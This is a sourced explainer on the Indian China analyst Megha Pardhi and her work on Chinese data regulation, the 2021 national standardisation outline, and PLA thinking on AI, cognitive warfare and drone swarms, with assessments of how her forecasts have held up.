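# Megha Pardhi on China's AI strategy and technology standards

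## Who is Megha Pardhi, and what has Pardhi written about Chinese technology?

Megha Pardhi is an Indian analyst of China who reads Chinese official and military writing on technology and explains it in English. She writes mainly about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and especially about what its officers hope to do with artificial intelligence. She has also written about Chinese rules on data and the internet, and about China's plan for technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together. Her small body of work consists of a newsletter, some press articles and a few papers for the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore. Nearly all of it appeared between 2021 and 2023.

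Pardhi trained first as an engineer, with a bachelor's degree in electronics and telecommunication from the Maharashtra Institute of Technology in Pune, and also has a master's in politics and international relations from Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, according to the Takshashila Institution's biography *Megha Pardhi*. She speaks Hindi, English and Marathi, and her knowledge of Mandarin matters because her sources are largely articles by Chinese officers and officials. She interned at two Delhi think tanks, the Observer Research Foundation and the Institute of Chinese Studies, and in two parts of the Indian government, the Ministry of External Affairs and the policy-planning body NITI Aayog. She seems to have specialised in the military later, since the Institute of Chinese Studies' profile *Megha Pardhi*, which dates from her internship there, doesn't include the PLA among her interests.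 It lists technology and international relations, the foreign policies of India and China, and international relations theory.

She then worked as a research analyst in China studies in the Takshashila Institution's Indo-Pacific Studies programme. The institution now describes the job in the past tense, but does not say when she left or name a later employer.

Takshashila researches and teaches public policy. The South China Morning Post calls it a public policy think tank on its author page *Megha Pardhi*, and ORCA calls it a "public policy education center" in its profile *Manoj Kewalramani*. Its fields, listed on the Takshashila Institution's *Research* page, include advanced biology, economic policy, military technology and what it calls high-tech geopolitics. Close reading of Chinese sources is fairly common there. Kewalramani, who chairs the Indo-Pacific programme, writes a weekly newsletter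 on China from an Indian perspective and a daily one on Chinese news coverage.

Pardhi co-wrote much of her longer work, most often with Arjun Gargeyas, a Takshashila colleague. Their paper *China's Technical Standardisation Framework* (Pardhi and Gargeyas, 2022) analysed the official Chinese standards plan of October 2021. They covered the same plan for a wider readership in The Diplomat's *What's Behind China's New National Standardization Outline Document* (2022), and also wrote a South China Morning Post article on emerging technologies in the PLA. With Kewalramani, Pardhi wrote a research note on Chinese perceptions of the Ukraine conflict. The two also wrote a November 2021 paper with another colleague, Suyash Desai, on tensions across the Taiwan Strait and India's interests in them.

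That paper is the closest Pardhi comes to writing about Indian policy. The Takshashila Institution's *Commentary* listing credits Gargeyas alone for the columns on India's electronics tariffs, its quantum programme and its technology partnerships with Japan and Australia. Takshashila lists nothing by Pardhi on semiconductors or US export controls, and no set of recommendations by Pardhi for India.

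### China Tech Dispatch

Pardhi's longest-running solo project is the newsletter *China Tech Dispatch*, which she started in about 2021 under the subtitle "Technology and Warfare: Reading Chinese Point of View". In April 2023 she told readers that it followed "informatized" and "intelligent" warfare, new technologies, and the discussion of both in official and state-sponsored sources, according to the newsletter's entry in Reletter's directory. The PLA uses the first term for war fought through information networks, sensors and precision weapons. The second, more commonly translated as "intelligentised" warfare, is the stage the PLA expects next, in which AI and autonomous systems shape how war is fought.

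Pardhi's 2026 issue "From Bamboo Lances to Drone Swarms" is a clear example of her method. It covers an article by Liu Zhengxu and Li Xiaoyang in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, that used the Mandarin Duck Formation, a small Ming dynasty tactical unit, to explain a present-day idea about joint operations. Pardhi named both writers, gave the formation's name in Chinese characters and Roman spelling, and explained the history that English readers would not know.

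This work is more translation and selection than argument, and it has the strengths and weaknesses of its sources. An article in *PLA Daily* is decent evidence of what Chinese officers are discussing, but much weaker evidence of what equipment the PLA owns or what its commanders have decided. Pardhi chose the articles herself, and a reader who sees only her selection cannot tell how typical they are.

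Takshashila describes the newsletter as weekly, but its schedule was uneven. Pardhi published eight issues in the eight weeks between 16 May and 11 July 2022, and two more in August. She then stopped until April 2023, when she published two issues on ChatGPT and warfare and spoke of fortnightly updates. She resumed three years later, in 2026, with two issues, including the one on the Mandarin Duck Formation. Both start from articles in *PLA Daily*.

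### Rules for data and the internet

For a few months in 2022, readers could also use the newsletter to follow Chinese regulation. Most of the rules it covered came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and algorithms. Pardhi's list of issues in *China Tech Dispatch* shows twelve from May 2022 to April 2023, and five of them have a regulation or a data agreement in the title. The titles don't indicate her opinion of their subjects.

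| Issue | Rule or agreement | Military subject in the same issue |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2022 | CAC guidelines to protect minors online | The air force in informatised and intelligentised warfare |
| 13 June 2022 | Data security agreement between China and five Central Asian states | New trends in intelligentised warfare |
| 20 June 2022 | CAC rules on internet comments and on mobile apps | Intelligentised combat capability |
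| 28 June 2022 | Guidelines for streamers from the national broadcasting regulator | Joint operations by crewed and uncrewed forces |
| 22 August 2022 | Security assessment for data leaving China | Battle in the "quasi-cognitive domain" |

No issue in the list deals with regulation alone. Pardhi wrote for people who follow the PLA, and she covered domestic internet rules as a second item. She made part of the case for pairing the two in a December 2021 Asia Times article on China's proposal to regulate military AI, where she pointed out that armed forces can use models that developers trained on civilian data. On that view, a rule about who may hold or export civilian data is also of some military interest.

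Pardhi covered the Central Asian agreement five days after it was signed. Digital Policy Alert's *Global Data Security Initiative* records that China signed it with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan on 8 June 2022. The signatories accepted a set of principles on international and cross-border data. Li (2022), in *China's Data Security Cooperation Initiatives and Their Implications*, considered the agreement alongside a similar one with Arab states and inferred that China wants to set the standard for global data governance, even if this sharpens its rivalry with the United States.

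### The assessment for data exports

Pardhi's August 2022 issue covered a rule that affects almost any large company with customers in China. Its title uses a literal translation of the Chinese, "Data Exit Security Assessment Measures"; lawyers more often write "outbound data transfer". Feng, Lu and Xue, in *Chinese guidelines for security assessments of outbound data transfers*, trace official interest in the subject to the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. The CAC published a draft of the measures on 29 October 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *China Refines Supportive Measures for Data Exit Security Evaluation* (2021). The final version took effect on 1 September 2022, ten days after Pardhi's issue.

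The measures oblige some companies to get the state's clearance before they send data abroad. Securiti, in *China's New Measures for Security Assessment of Data Exports*, sets out the original triggers, any one of which was enough:

- The company sent "important data" overseas, an official category for data that bears on national security or the public interest.
- It processed the personal information of more than one million people.
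- Since 1 January 2021 it had sent abroad the personal information of 100,000 people, or the sensitive personal information of 10,000.
- The CAC decided that the case needed an assessment for some other reason.

The one-million test was based on how many people's data a company held, not how much data it exported, so a retailer with two million Chinese customers needed clearance to send even a few hundred of their records to a head office abroad.

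A company that met a trigger first had to assess the risks itself. It then applied to its provincial cyberspace office, which passed the file to the CAC in Beijing. According to Asia Growth Partners in *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment*, officials examine whether the transfer is legal and necessary, how well the recipient's country protects data, and how large and sensitive the data set is. They also weigh the risks to individuals, national security and the public interest.

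The CAC still requires the assessment, but for fewer companies since March 2024, when it relaxed the thresholds in its Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows. A company that does not run critical infrastructure now needs the assessment if it exports important data, or if in one calendar year it exports the personal information of more than one million people or the sensitive information of more than 10,000. These thresholds are based on the number of people whose data leaves the country, so the retailer with its few hundred ordinary records no longer needs the assessment. Asia Growth Partners still rank the assessment as the most stringent of three legal routes for exporting data. The other two are a standard contract with the foreign recipient and a certificate from an approved body.

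Companies that handle important data must also check their own security every year, even if they don't export any data. CMS reports in *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* that the CAC and two ministries issued detailed rules for this check on 18 June 2026, effective 20 August.

### The national computing network

Pardhi has also covered China's infrastructure for storing and processing data. Gargeyas interviewed her on the Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Dispatch* podcast about what China's newly announced "National Computing Network" meant for the country's technology. She also wrote about the scheme for Asia Times, where it was called the "East Data West Computation Project".

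The plan is to put data centres in western China, where land and power are plentiful, to do computing work for the richer cities of the east. In *More Than Meets the AI*, Hanso (2025) describes the plan's eight hubs and ten large clusters of data centres. Hanso compares it to the national projects that move water, electricity and gas across China, with computing as the fourth resource.

Pardhi opens her article with the project's aims. In the first lines, which appear on Asia Times' author page *Megha Pardhi*, she mentions green energy goals and development in the poorer west, and expects the project to contribute to "Digital China", the government's digitalisation programme. According to Asia Property Awards' summary of the article, *Mainland China increases efforts to fulfil its digitalisation goals*, she also wrote that the project would raise China's total computing power and would probably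 help the military build a high-tech force.

The scheme has gone less well than its planners hoped. ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* partly accepts the original logic, since in 2022 the east had 80% of China's computing power and the west had 70% of its renewable energy. But the best place for a data centre depends on more than cheap electricity. ChinaTalk argues that officials settled on the slogan before it was clear where AI data centres would be practical, and now have to retreat from it. The criticism is mainly of the planners, but it also weakens forecasts that relied on the plan's aims to predict its results, as Pardhi's hopes for "Digital China" partly did.

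### Accusing the United States of hacking

Pardhi gave the fullest statement of her own views on Chinese internet policy in *China's New Focus on US Cyber Activities* (2022), which she wrote alone for The Diplomat. She argued that Beijing had changed how it publicly answers accusations of hacking.

For years, American companies and agencies had published detailed accounts of Chinese cyberattacks. Pardhi cites examples from the security firm Mandiant, the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and televised hearings. China had mostly replied with totals of American hacking attempts, which some Chinese commentators thought was a weak response. Hu Xijin, former editor of the state-owned *Global Times*, complained on his blog that China had only "dry numbers" to offer. Days later, a Chinese security company, Pangu Lab, released a detailed report on American cyber espionage.

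As evidence of a new approach, Pardhi cites the Foreign Ministry's separate spokesperson's remarks on each of three such reports, from Pangu Lab, the security company Qihoo 360 and China's national computer emergency team. She also noted that Pangu Lab published in English as well as Mandarin and listed alleged targets in India, Britain, Australia and Japan. In March 2022 the ministry's spokesperson, Wang Wenbin, said that the United States did not spare even its allies. Pardhi thought the message was meant for those allies as much as for Washington, and expected more such messages as relations worsened.

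The article is about how China uses the accusations. Pardhi does not try to settle whether they are true, and writes of countries the Americans had "allegedly penetrated". She argues convincingly that the ministry was promoting the reports, since it did so in public. Her further claim, that the company reports are part of a single strategy run from Beijing, rests on their timing and on officials repeating them. Neither shows that the government ordered the reports, and a security company might have its own reasons to publish findings that please the state.

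## What does Pardhi say about China's plan for technical standards?

China published its National Standardisation Development Outline (the Standardisation Outline) in October 2021, and Pardhi and Gargeyas published an issue paper on it three months later. They argued that the Chinese government wanted better standards to upgrade industry at home and gain influence abroad. They also called the plan's goals "lofty" and expected interoperability, over-standardisation and geopolitical pushback to be obstacles. Pushback has since been the most visible of these, but China has still taken a larger part in the bodies that write standards.

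Takshashila's web page for the paper lists Pardhi first, but the cover of the PDF lists Gargeyas first, so the order of the names doesn't show who wrote what.

### Why standards bring money and influence

The money comes mainly from patents. When a standard includes a patented technique, every manufacturer that follows the standard needs a licence from the patent's owner. If the owner charged one dollar a phone, a rival that sold 50 million phones a year would owe it $50 million a year, even if the rival bought none of the owner's equipment. Voo and Creemers (2021), in *China’s Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies*, point out that the owner can spend this income on research to strengthen its position further. Some standards bodies deliberately avoid fees, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which charges nothing for the Internet Protocol because it wants everyone to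 use it.

Technical standards give influence because switching away from them is expensive. Once phone makers and network operators have built around a standard, they can't leave it without redesigning products and replacing equipment. Ifri's *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization* (2020), which Pardhi and Gargeyas cite, describes this as a lock-in effect, because later technologies build on the ones in the standard. A company whose technology wasn't chosen may have to adapt its products at its own expense. Voo and Creemers also argue that the more international standards depend on Chinese technology, the harder it is for other governments to limit China's place in the digital economy.

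Mobile networks are the usual example. Gargeyas wrote in *China’s ‘Standards 2035’ Project Could Result in a Technological Cold War* (2021) that Chinese telecoms companies had long paid large sums to foreign patent owners such as Qualcomm and Cisco. With 5G, Huawei became a major patent owner itself. It sent 3,098 engineers to the 5G meetings of 3GPP, the partnership of telecoms standards bodies that drafted the specifications, and submitted 19,473 contributions, more than any other company in both cases. Voo and Creemers cite an estimate that Huawei's share of the relevant patents rose from about 10% for 4G to about 15% for 5G. ZTE, also Chinese, had 12%, Samsung 13% and Ericsson 7%.

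It is hard to estimate from these shares how much the patents earn. Many licence terms are confidential, and a simple count gives patents on minor and vital features the same weight. Some analysts think Huawei's patents are more peripheral than those of Qualcomm, Nokia or Ericsson. In their January 2022 article for The Diplomat, Pardhi and Gargeyas wrote of "Huawei dominating the 5G standards". That is too strong, since companies outside China owned most of the patents.

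### The Outline and China Standards 2035

The Outline, a policy document from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, sets tasks for ministries and provinces. According to Pardhi and Gargeyas, it consolidates the goals of China Standards 2035, a project that made headlines in April 2020. Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) explain in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that the earlier project was a multi-year research effort led by the Standardization Administration of China. Its recommendations met fierce resistance from other ministries and from local standards offices, which thought they would lose their own power to set standards. The central government then used the Outline to tell all of them what it wanted.

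The *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), as translated by the European liaison project SESEC, sets numerical targets for 2025 but none for 2035. By 2025, China was to cut the average time for writing a national standard to under 18 months, set up more than 50 "innovation bases" for standards, and convert more than 85% of international standards into domestic ones. Gong and Zhang (2025), in *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, put the conversion rate at 38% in 2001. Sheehan and colleagues give the 85% target little weight because officials can easily stretch what counts as an international standard or as alignment with one.

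Pardhi and Gargeyas tabulate seven areas of work, with 31 tasks among them:

| Area of work | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technological innovation | 3 | Research on standards in key fields; turning scientific results into standards |
| Industry | 5 | Industrial upgrading, new products, stable supply chains, new infrastructure |
| Green development | 5 | Carbon neutrality, natural resources, green production and consumption |
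| Urban, rural and social development | 6 | Rural revitalisation, public safety, basic public services |
| Opening up to the outside world | 3 | Exchanges with international organisations; standards that ease trade |
| Reform and innovation | 5 | The supply of standards; supervision of how organisations write and apply them |
| Foundations | 4 | Technical support, a standards service industry, training |

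The table follows the Outline's chapters and sections, with one row for each chapter, so it reflects what Chinese officials planned rather than what Pardhi and Gargeyas thought most important. It still shows that the plan covers much more than dominating world technology. Only three of the 31 tasks fall under opening up to the outside world, and the rest extend as far as rural toilets, funeral services and home-stay tourism. One industrial task calls for standards on moving data across borders, a subject Pardhi also followed through the CAC's export rules.

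### The link with the 2017 AI plan

Pardhi and Gargeyas describe the Outline as one of many documents that supplement existing national strategies. The strategies they cite include the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also calls for the value of the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 1 trillion in 2030.

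Standards were part of China's AI strategy from the start. China planned to have its first AI standards by 2020 and then develop a fuller set covering interoperability, industrial uses, network security and privacy. The State Council encouraged AI companies to take part in international standards work or lead it. It also wanted Chinese standards to "go out" to help Chinese AI products enter foreign markets, and it called for new international AI organisations and jointly written international standards.

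The Outline adds little that is specific to AI. It mentions AI only twice in its main text, first alongside quantum information and biotechnology as a field for standards research, and later as a tool for quality management. But it makes standards an expected product of major science and technology projects and promises rewards for important standards. A team on a state-funded AI project would therefore have a reason to produce a draft standard as well as a working system.

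### Industry at home and influence abroad

In The Diplomat, Pardhi and Gargeyas treated the domestic side of the plan as an extension of Made in China 2025, the government's programme for upgrading manufacturing. They wrote that China's exports had halved as a share of GDP over the past decade, and that licences and royalties could bring its manufacturers new gains.

Officials can also set a standard high so that manufacturers have to improve their processes to meet it. Sheehan and colleagues quote a Chinese standards official who told the scholar Tim Rühlig, "We need better quality and therefore higher technical standards." Outside China, they write, governments and companies mostly expect standards only to make products compatible and easy to compare.

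The foreign side of the plan depends on this domestic work. The Diplomat summarized the article as arguing that China must first attend to its domestic standards if it wants to lead the world in setting them. Green technology is an example. China already led in solar power and electric-vehicle batteries, and Pardhi and Gargeyas thought climate standards would both support its environmental commitments and help its companies capture markets.

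Pardhi and Gargeyas expected China to seek more leading posts in international standards bodies and to carry its standards into other countries through the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme. They concluded that the ultimate goal was to help Chinese standards "attain global status". The Outline is milder, promising mutually beneficial partnerships, active adoption of international standards and a role for foreign-owned companies in writing Chinese ones. Their conclusion goes beyond the text, though the 2017 plan's language about standards "going out" gives it some support.

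Gargeyas was blunter when writing alone. In the September 2021 article for The Diplomat, Gargeyas argued that China aimed to create its own technological bloc and called standards a "weapon" for displacing the West. Pardhi is not credited on that article or on Gargeyas's *India Can Take Lessons From China's Technical Standardisation Strategy*, which criticised Indian policy for its fixation on products and their quality. Takshashila's *Why China's Quest to Dominate Global Tech Standards Looks Far-fetched* has no byline on the institution's site, so it is not evidence of Pardhi's opinion.

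### Interoperability

The paper's summary gives each of the three obstacles only a word or two, and the joint Diplomat article does not discuss them. Other analysts' work and China's history make it clearer how these obstacles work.

A country that writes its own standard can keep foreign products out, but its manufacturers may then have to build one version for the home market and another for export. China deliberately took this approach in the 1990s and early 2000s. 3GPP accepted China's 3G mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, in 2001, but it was never widely adopted abroad, and China's WAPI standard for wireless networks lost to Wi-Fi. Voo and Creemers think that compulsory use of such standards may have raised Chinese companies' costs and narrowed their foreign markets. *Standardisation in practice*, a chapter of the Dutch think tank Clingendael's 2025 report on China, is more positive and credits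 TD-SCDMA with teaching China how standards bodies work.

China seems less exposed to this problem now because it mostly tries to change the international system from inside. By September 2019 it had signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions, according to another chapter, Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. Partners that adopt Chinese specifications become more likely to support them later in international bodies. The agreements are bilateral and cover particular sectors, so they don't look like an attempt to build a complete rival system.

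One exception is an alliance for car chips that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up in 2024. All its members are Chinese, including the carmaker BYD and the chipmaker SMIC. Its main purpose is to reduce imports, but Clingendael thinks it probably also helps the members coordinate on standards. If they settle on specifications that foreign carmakers don't use, the old problem could return.

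### Over-standardisation

According to Carnegie's article, a government that standardises too early may lock companies into one technology while the field is still changing, and Western companies have often benefited from competition between standards. Early lock-in is an obvious risk in AI, because the leading systems change within months.

It can also produce too many standards. Voo and Creemers found that China paid companies for filing a standards application, whether or not anyone adopted the standard. Practitioners cited by Clingendael in 2025 said the large volume of Chinese submissions could slow or overwhelm international committees. The Outline promised to move from quantity to quality, but it also called for subsidies for standards work, particularly on emerging technologies, according to the International Trade Administration's *China National Standardization Development*. Unless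 officials pay for results, the subsidies will probably encourage more filing.

There is less evidence on AI itself. ORCA's *Shaping next generation technology* reports that China launched an AI standardisation committee in December 2024, with 41 members, including representatives of Baidu and Peking University. A government action plan on information standards for 2024 to 2027 also targets AI. China has therefore followed through on its intention to write AI standards, though it may be writing them too early. The committee's mixed membership is mildly reassuring on that point, because companies that build AI are well placed to notice when a standard has gone out of date.

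### Geopolitical pushback

Foreign governments can resist a Chinese standard because they distrust its origin, or they can restrict the company behind it, which can work even after the standard has been agreed. Pardhi and Gargeyas cite a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei's revenue fell 38% as American sanctions took hold. Huawei still owned its 5G patents, but they did not protect its sales.

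The best-known case of resistance to a proposal is "New IP", a future internet architecture that Huawei proposed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 2019. The Financial Times reported that the design would let a central point in the network block traffic to and from a given address. According to Voo and Creemers, some of the alarm was mistaken, because Huawei had asked the ITU to begin research and had not submitted a standard. Clingendael attributes the proposal's failure to both political resistance and a lack of technical detail. New IP is therefore weaker evidence of resistance than it first appears.

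Chinese conduct has also given other countries reason to be suspicious. Carnegie's article mentions reports that Chinese participants in standards bodies had to vote for Huawei's proposals, though it does not establish how often this happened. Clingendael says that European practitioners still report coordinated voting, which the rules forbid.

China is still active in international standards work. In March 2025 it took part in 778 technical committees of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, more than any other country that Clingendael lists. Germany took part in 721 and the United States in 562. China had a less prominent role in running the committees, with 90 secretariats, which help to set the agenda, compared with Germany's 134. Clingendael's text ranks China second in secretariats, but its table gives the United States 92, which puts China third.

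China is also trying to shape 6G standards early. ORCA writes that China introduced three 6G standards at the ITU in July 2024. Clingendael, more cautiously, writes that the ITU approved three Chinese proposals that September as candidate frameworks for further study, which would leave them far from being standards that phone makers must follow. Voo and Creemers likewise treated Chinese contributions to the ITU in general as a measure of effort, not success.

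The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) may offer China a way around resistance in the older bodies. Kotasthane (2026) reports in *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won’t Last*, a Takshashila commentary, that 29 countries have agreed to bring it into operation. China created and hosts the organisation, which Kotasthane describes as a Belt and Road Initiative for AI, made up of countries already in China's strategic circle. WAICO fits the 2017 plan's call for international AI organisations and a line in the Outline about encouraging international standards organisations to settle in China.

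But WAICO is at best partial evidence against Pardhi and Gargeyas's forecast. Kotasthane does not describe it as a body that writes technical standards. Even if it did write them, approval from 29 friendly countries would not oblige American or European companies to follow them. China could just as easily have formed an organisation of its partners because of pushback as after overcoming it.

Chinese AI could also spread without help from any organisation. Voo and Creemers note that a product sometimes becomes a standard simply because so many people use it. Kotasthane says that Chinese models cost a fraction of what American proprietary ones do, are not far behind the frontier, and are often open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. If developers build their products around these models, they will find it hard to switch, much as happened with 5G. Kotasthane doubts that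 the openness will last and predicts that Beijing will put export controls on China's best open-weight models before 2028.

### Carnegie in 2021 and Clingendael in 2025

Pardhi and Gargeyas's judgement is close to that of Sheehan and colleagues in their October 2021 article for Carnegie. Both works take the plan seriously but doubt that it will go smoothly. The similarity is partly because Pardhi and Gargeyas had read the article, which their issue paper cites, so the shared worry about excessive or premature standards should not count as two independent findings.

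Carnegie mainly advised against overreacting. It thought that much of the plan needed no foreign response and that the slow shift towards standards written by industry was potentially good news. It recommended that other governments find out exactly where Chinese participants were breaking the rules and help standards bodies tighten their voting procedures, but warned that trying to shut out Chinese researchers and companies would backfire.

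Clingendael is more worried. Its *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?* (2025) argues that China has aligned its companies, state institutions and diplomacy to embed Chinese standards in the world economy, while Europe loses influence. The paper draws on more than three further years of evidence, and China's growing role in committees supports its account of the trend. But it was also written to persuade European governments to act, and some of its figures are less alarming than its conclusions. For example, EU countries together are still far better represented in ISO than China.

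The issue paper holds up fairly well. Its account of China's motives matches what China has done since, and over-standardisation and pushback both turned out to be real problems. It was probably least useful on interoperability, where China had already begun to learn from its own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA.

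## How does Pardhi think China's military means to use AI?

Pardhi thinks the PLA wants AI largely to make up for its weaknesses against the United States. She argued this most directly in a 2022 newspaper article with Gargeyas. Her newsletter goes into more detail, but mainly about Chinese officers' ideas. Later evidence supports the broad argument, particularly on drones, but there is much less evidence on AI that would help commanders make decisions.

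### Closing the gap with the United States

Pardhi and Gargeyas (2022) began *How emerging technologies are driving China's readiness for modern warfare*, published in the South China Morning Post, by comparing defence budgets. Premier Li Keqiang had just presented a budget of 1.45 trillion yuan, about US$230 billion, while the American budget looked likely to exceed US$770 billion. They wrote that this meant a significant gap in military power, which China's modernisation had so far aimed to narrow. New technology was attractive because it might let the PLA catch up without spending as much.

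The two budgets probably overstate the gap. Soldiers' pay and many other costs are lower in China, and the American budget covers forces around the world, while China keeps most of its forces near home. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact ratio, because the PLA measures itself against the American armed forces.

The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, and the government's 2015 white paper on military strategy both specifically mention outer space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, which armies use for radio and radar. According to Pardhi and Gargeyas, this doctrine led to the Strategic Support Force, a new branch for cyber and electronic warfare and other technical work. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* also lists satellites, crewed spaceflight and influence operations among the force's duties.

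They also explained the Chinese idea of *shashoujian*, or "assassin's mace", a technology that helps a weaker side offset a stronger one's advantages. A common example is a missile that can threaten an aircraft carrier costing many times as much. In their account, the search for such technologies has led to policies that promote dual-use technology, including AI and big data.

There is now direct evidence that the PLA looks to civilian industry for help. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines the PLA's published requests for proposals from equipment suppliers. CSET found the requests strikingly explicit, even for sensitive space and cyber capabilities. It thinks the PLA probably wrote them this way to attract commercial suppliers outside the traditional defence industry.

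Some of the article's other examples are about quantum technology. Inside Quantum Technology's *Dual-use technologies are driving China's readiness for modern warfare* (2022), a summary for readers in that industry, mentions reported successes with a quantum radar and a submarine detector. It also describes a quantum communication network that the physicist Pan Jianwei's team demonstrated in 2021, and presents it as a step towards "impenetrable" military communications. "Impenetrable" is too strong, because quantum methods can reveal an eavesdropper on the line but don't protect the computers or the people at either end.

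China dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024, after eight years. It divided the work among an Information Support Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Aerospace Force, according to the Takshashila Institution's summary of an article by Anushka Saxena. Asia Society thinks the likely motive was to give the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, closer control over these capabilities. The 2022 article is therefore out of date on how the PLA is organised, but its argument still holds because the PLA kept the missions and moved them closer to the top of the command structure.

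### From informatised to intelligentised warfare

The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping phases, which CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* calls mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation. Mechanisation means modern machinery, such as tanks, ships and aircraft. In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping called on the PLA to achieve basic mechanisation by 2020 and to speed up intelligentisation, so it began work on the third phase before it had finished the first.

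A drone illustrates the difference between the last two phases. In an informatised force, it might send video to a headquarters for an officer to review. In an intelligentised force, software might sort the video, point out what matters and suggest what to do next.

Chinese theorists expect the change to reach command. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, writes that they assume officers and AI will routinely make decisions together, each making up for the other's limits. Some theorists think the shift could be revolutionary, depending on how far AI develops.

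The term "intelligentised" is vague. Kania, an American analyst who has written about it since 2017, finds it hard to define precisely and says that PLA writers use it inconsistently. Pardhi and Gargeyas's definition, as summarised by Inside Quantum Technology, covers AI, quantum computing, edge computing (processing data close to where sensors collect it) and virtual reality. With a definition that wide, a commander could call almost any new equipment intelligentised, and outsiders would struggle to judge the PLA's progress.

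Chinese military writers agree fairly well on what AI is for. In about 370 military theory articles that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, they expected AI to change warfare mainly in four areas: battlefield awareness, decision-making, uncrewed weapons and cognitive warfare. Pardhi had covered articles on at least the last two in 2022, as well as on training and the "intelligent evolution" of reconnaissance, so her selection seems reasonably typical of the wider debate.

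The 2023 articles also discussed unreliable data, malfunctions, unintended escalation, loss of human control and enemy manipulation of AI systems. They give good reason to doubt the suggestion by some American experts that Chinese theorists overlook the weaknesses of AI. So does an article Pardhi covered in July 2022 on four ways to fight an "intelligent combat system", since working out how to defeat such a system involves recognising that it can fail.

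### Cognitive warfare and ChatGPT

Three of Pardhi's issues between May and August 2022 had "cognitive warfare" or a similar term in the title. The PLA treats people's perceptions as a domain of war, much like the sea or cyberspace. *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP, describes Chinese authors who expect language models and virtual reality to become new routes for attack in that domain. SCSP considers these writings useful for understanding Chinese strategic thinking, but says it is unclear whether the PLA can do what they propose.

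Zhang reports in *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT* that the PLA first discussed the program publicly in a *PLA Daily* article in early 2023. Its author thought that ChatGPT could help with gathering information and cognitive warfare, but that human inventiveness could still give an army an edge over it. Pardhi took up the debate in her two issues that April.

PLA writers were both worried about ChatGPT and interested in it. ChinaTalk's *The PLA on Generative AI* translates extracts from several military publications of the time. Some writers connected America's pursuit of technological supremacy with the export of its values, and thought the Western lead in generative AI was bad for China's information security. Others discussed how the PLA might use the technology to influence opinion.

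Evidence of practical work appeared within about two years. Apostol (2025), in *PLA's Generative AI Expansion in Chinese Military Intelligence Raises Global Concerns*, summarises a study by the security research team Insikt Group. The team found that the PLA and Chinese defence companies were developing intelligence tools based on proprietary and open-source language models. The tools are meant to analyse data, write reports and predict changes on the battlefield.

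Much of that is staff work rather than an attempt to win a war by changing minds, but the PLA hasn't dropped the more ambitious idea. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* reports that experts at the PLA's Academy of Military Science have written that generative models could produce media content to shape narratives and lower an opponent's morale. CSET also found requests for technology to generate and detect deepfakes, meaning realistic fake video or audio. These requests are better evidence of intent than the 2022 articles, because asking for bids means the PLA has at least decided to look for a supplier.

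### Drone swarms and ancient formations

Pardhi's other main military subject is how crewed and uncrewed forces might fight together, which she covered in a June 2022 issue. In September 2025, China displayed equipment for this at its Victory Day parade, including uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous jets that fly alongside piloted aircraft, according to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). The parade did not show how well the equipment works.

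Pardhi's two issues of 2026 cover articles that explain modern joint operations through old battles. The first issue is about the Mandarin Duck Formation, which the general Qi Jiguang devised in the sixteenth century. Men with shields, long bamboo lances and spears protected one another. Comparing it with a drone swarm is understandable, because a swarm can also divide different jobs among cheap drones that would be weak alone.

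Pardhi (2026), in *Modern Joint Operations*, discusses an even older case. In 707 BCE the Duke of Zheng defeated the King of Zhou with a formation that mixed infantry closely with chariots. The *PLA Daily* writer Jiang Ying uses the battle to argue that no single branch of an army can win alone. Pardhi compares Jiang's version with the *Zuo Zhuan*, an ancient chronicle, and keeps her own comments separate:

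| Subject | Jiang Ying's claim | Pardhi's comment |
|---|---|---|
| The formation | Infantry stood to the left, right and rear of each chariot. | The *Zuo Zhuan* places them behind, filling the gaps. Jiang's reading is reasonable but slightly different. |
| The lesson | The victory rested on the same idea as modern joint operations. | Jiang adds doctrine that the ancient text doesn't contain, and makes joint operations look like a Chinese tradition. |
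| The world today | "Great changes unseen in a century" are speeding up. | The phrase is Xi's, but Jiang uses it as ordinary vocabulary, without credit. |
| War and politics | War is a continuation of politics. | This is Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, whom Jiang doesn't name. |

The comments on vocabulary are the most useful part, because few English readers would recognise Xi's phrase without help. Pardhi is less convincing on Clausewitz. She concludes from Jiang's unattributed reference to him that the PLA has completely absorbed modern foreign military theory, which is a lot to infer from one article. She then says that how far the PLA accepts Clausewitz varies from case to case. She is more careful about a line from the poet Du Fu on limiting bloodshed, saying that her explanation of why Jiang chose it is her own inference.

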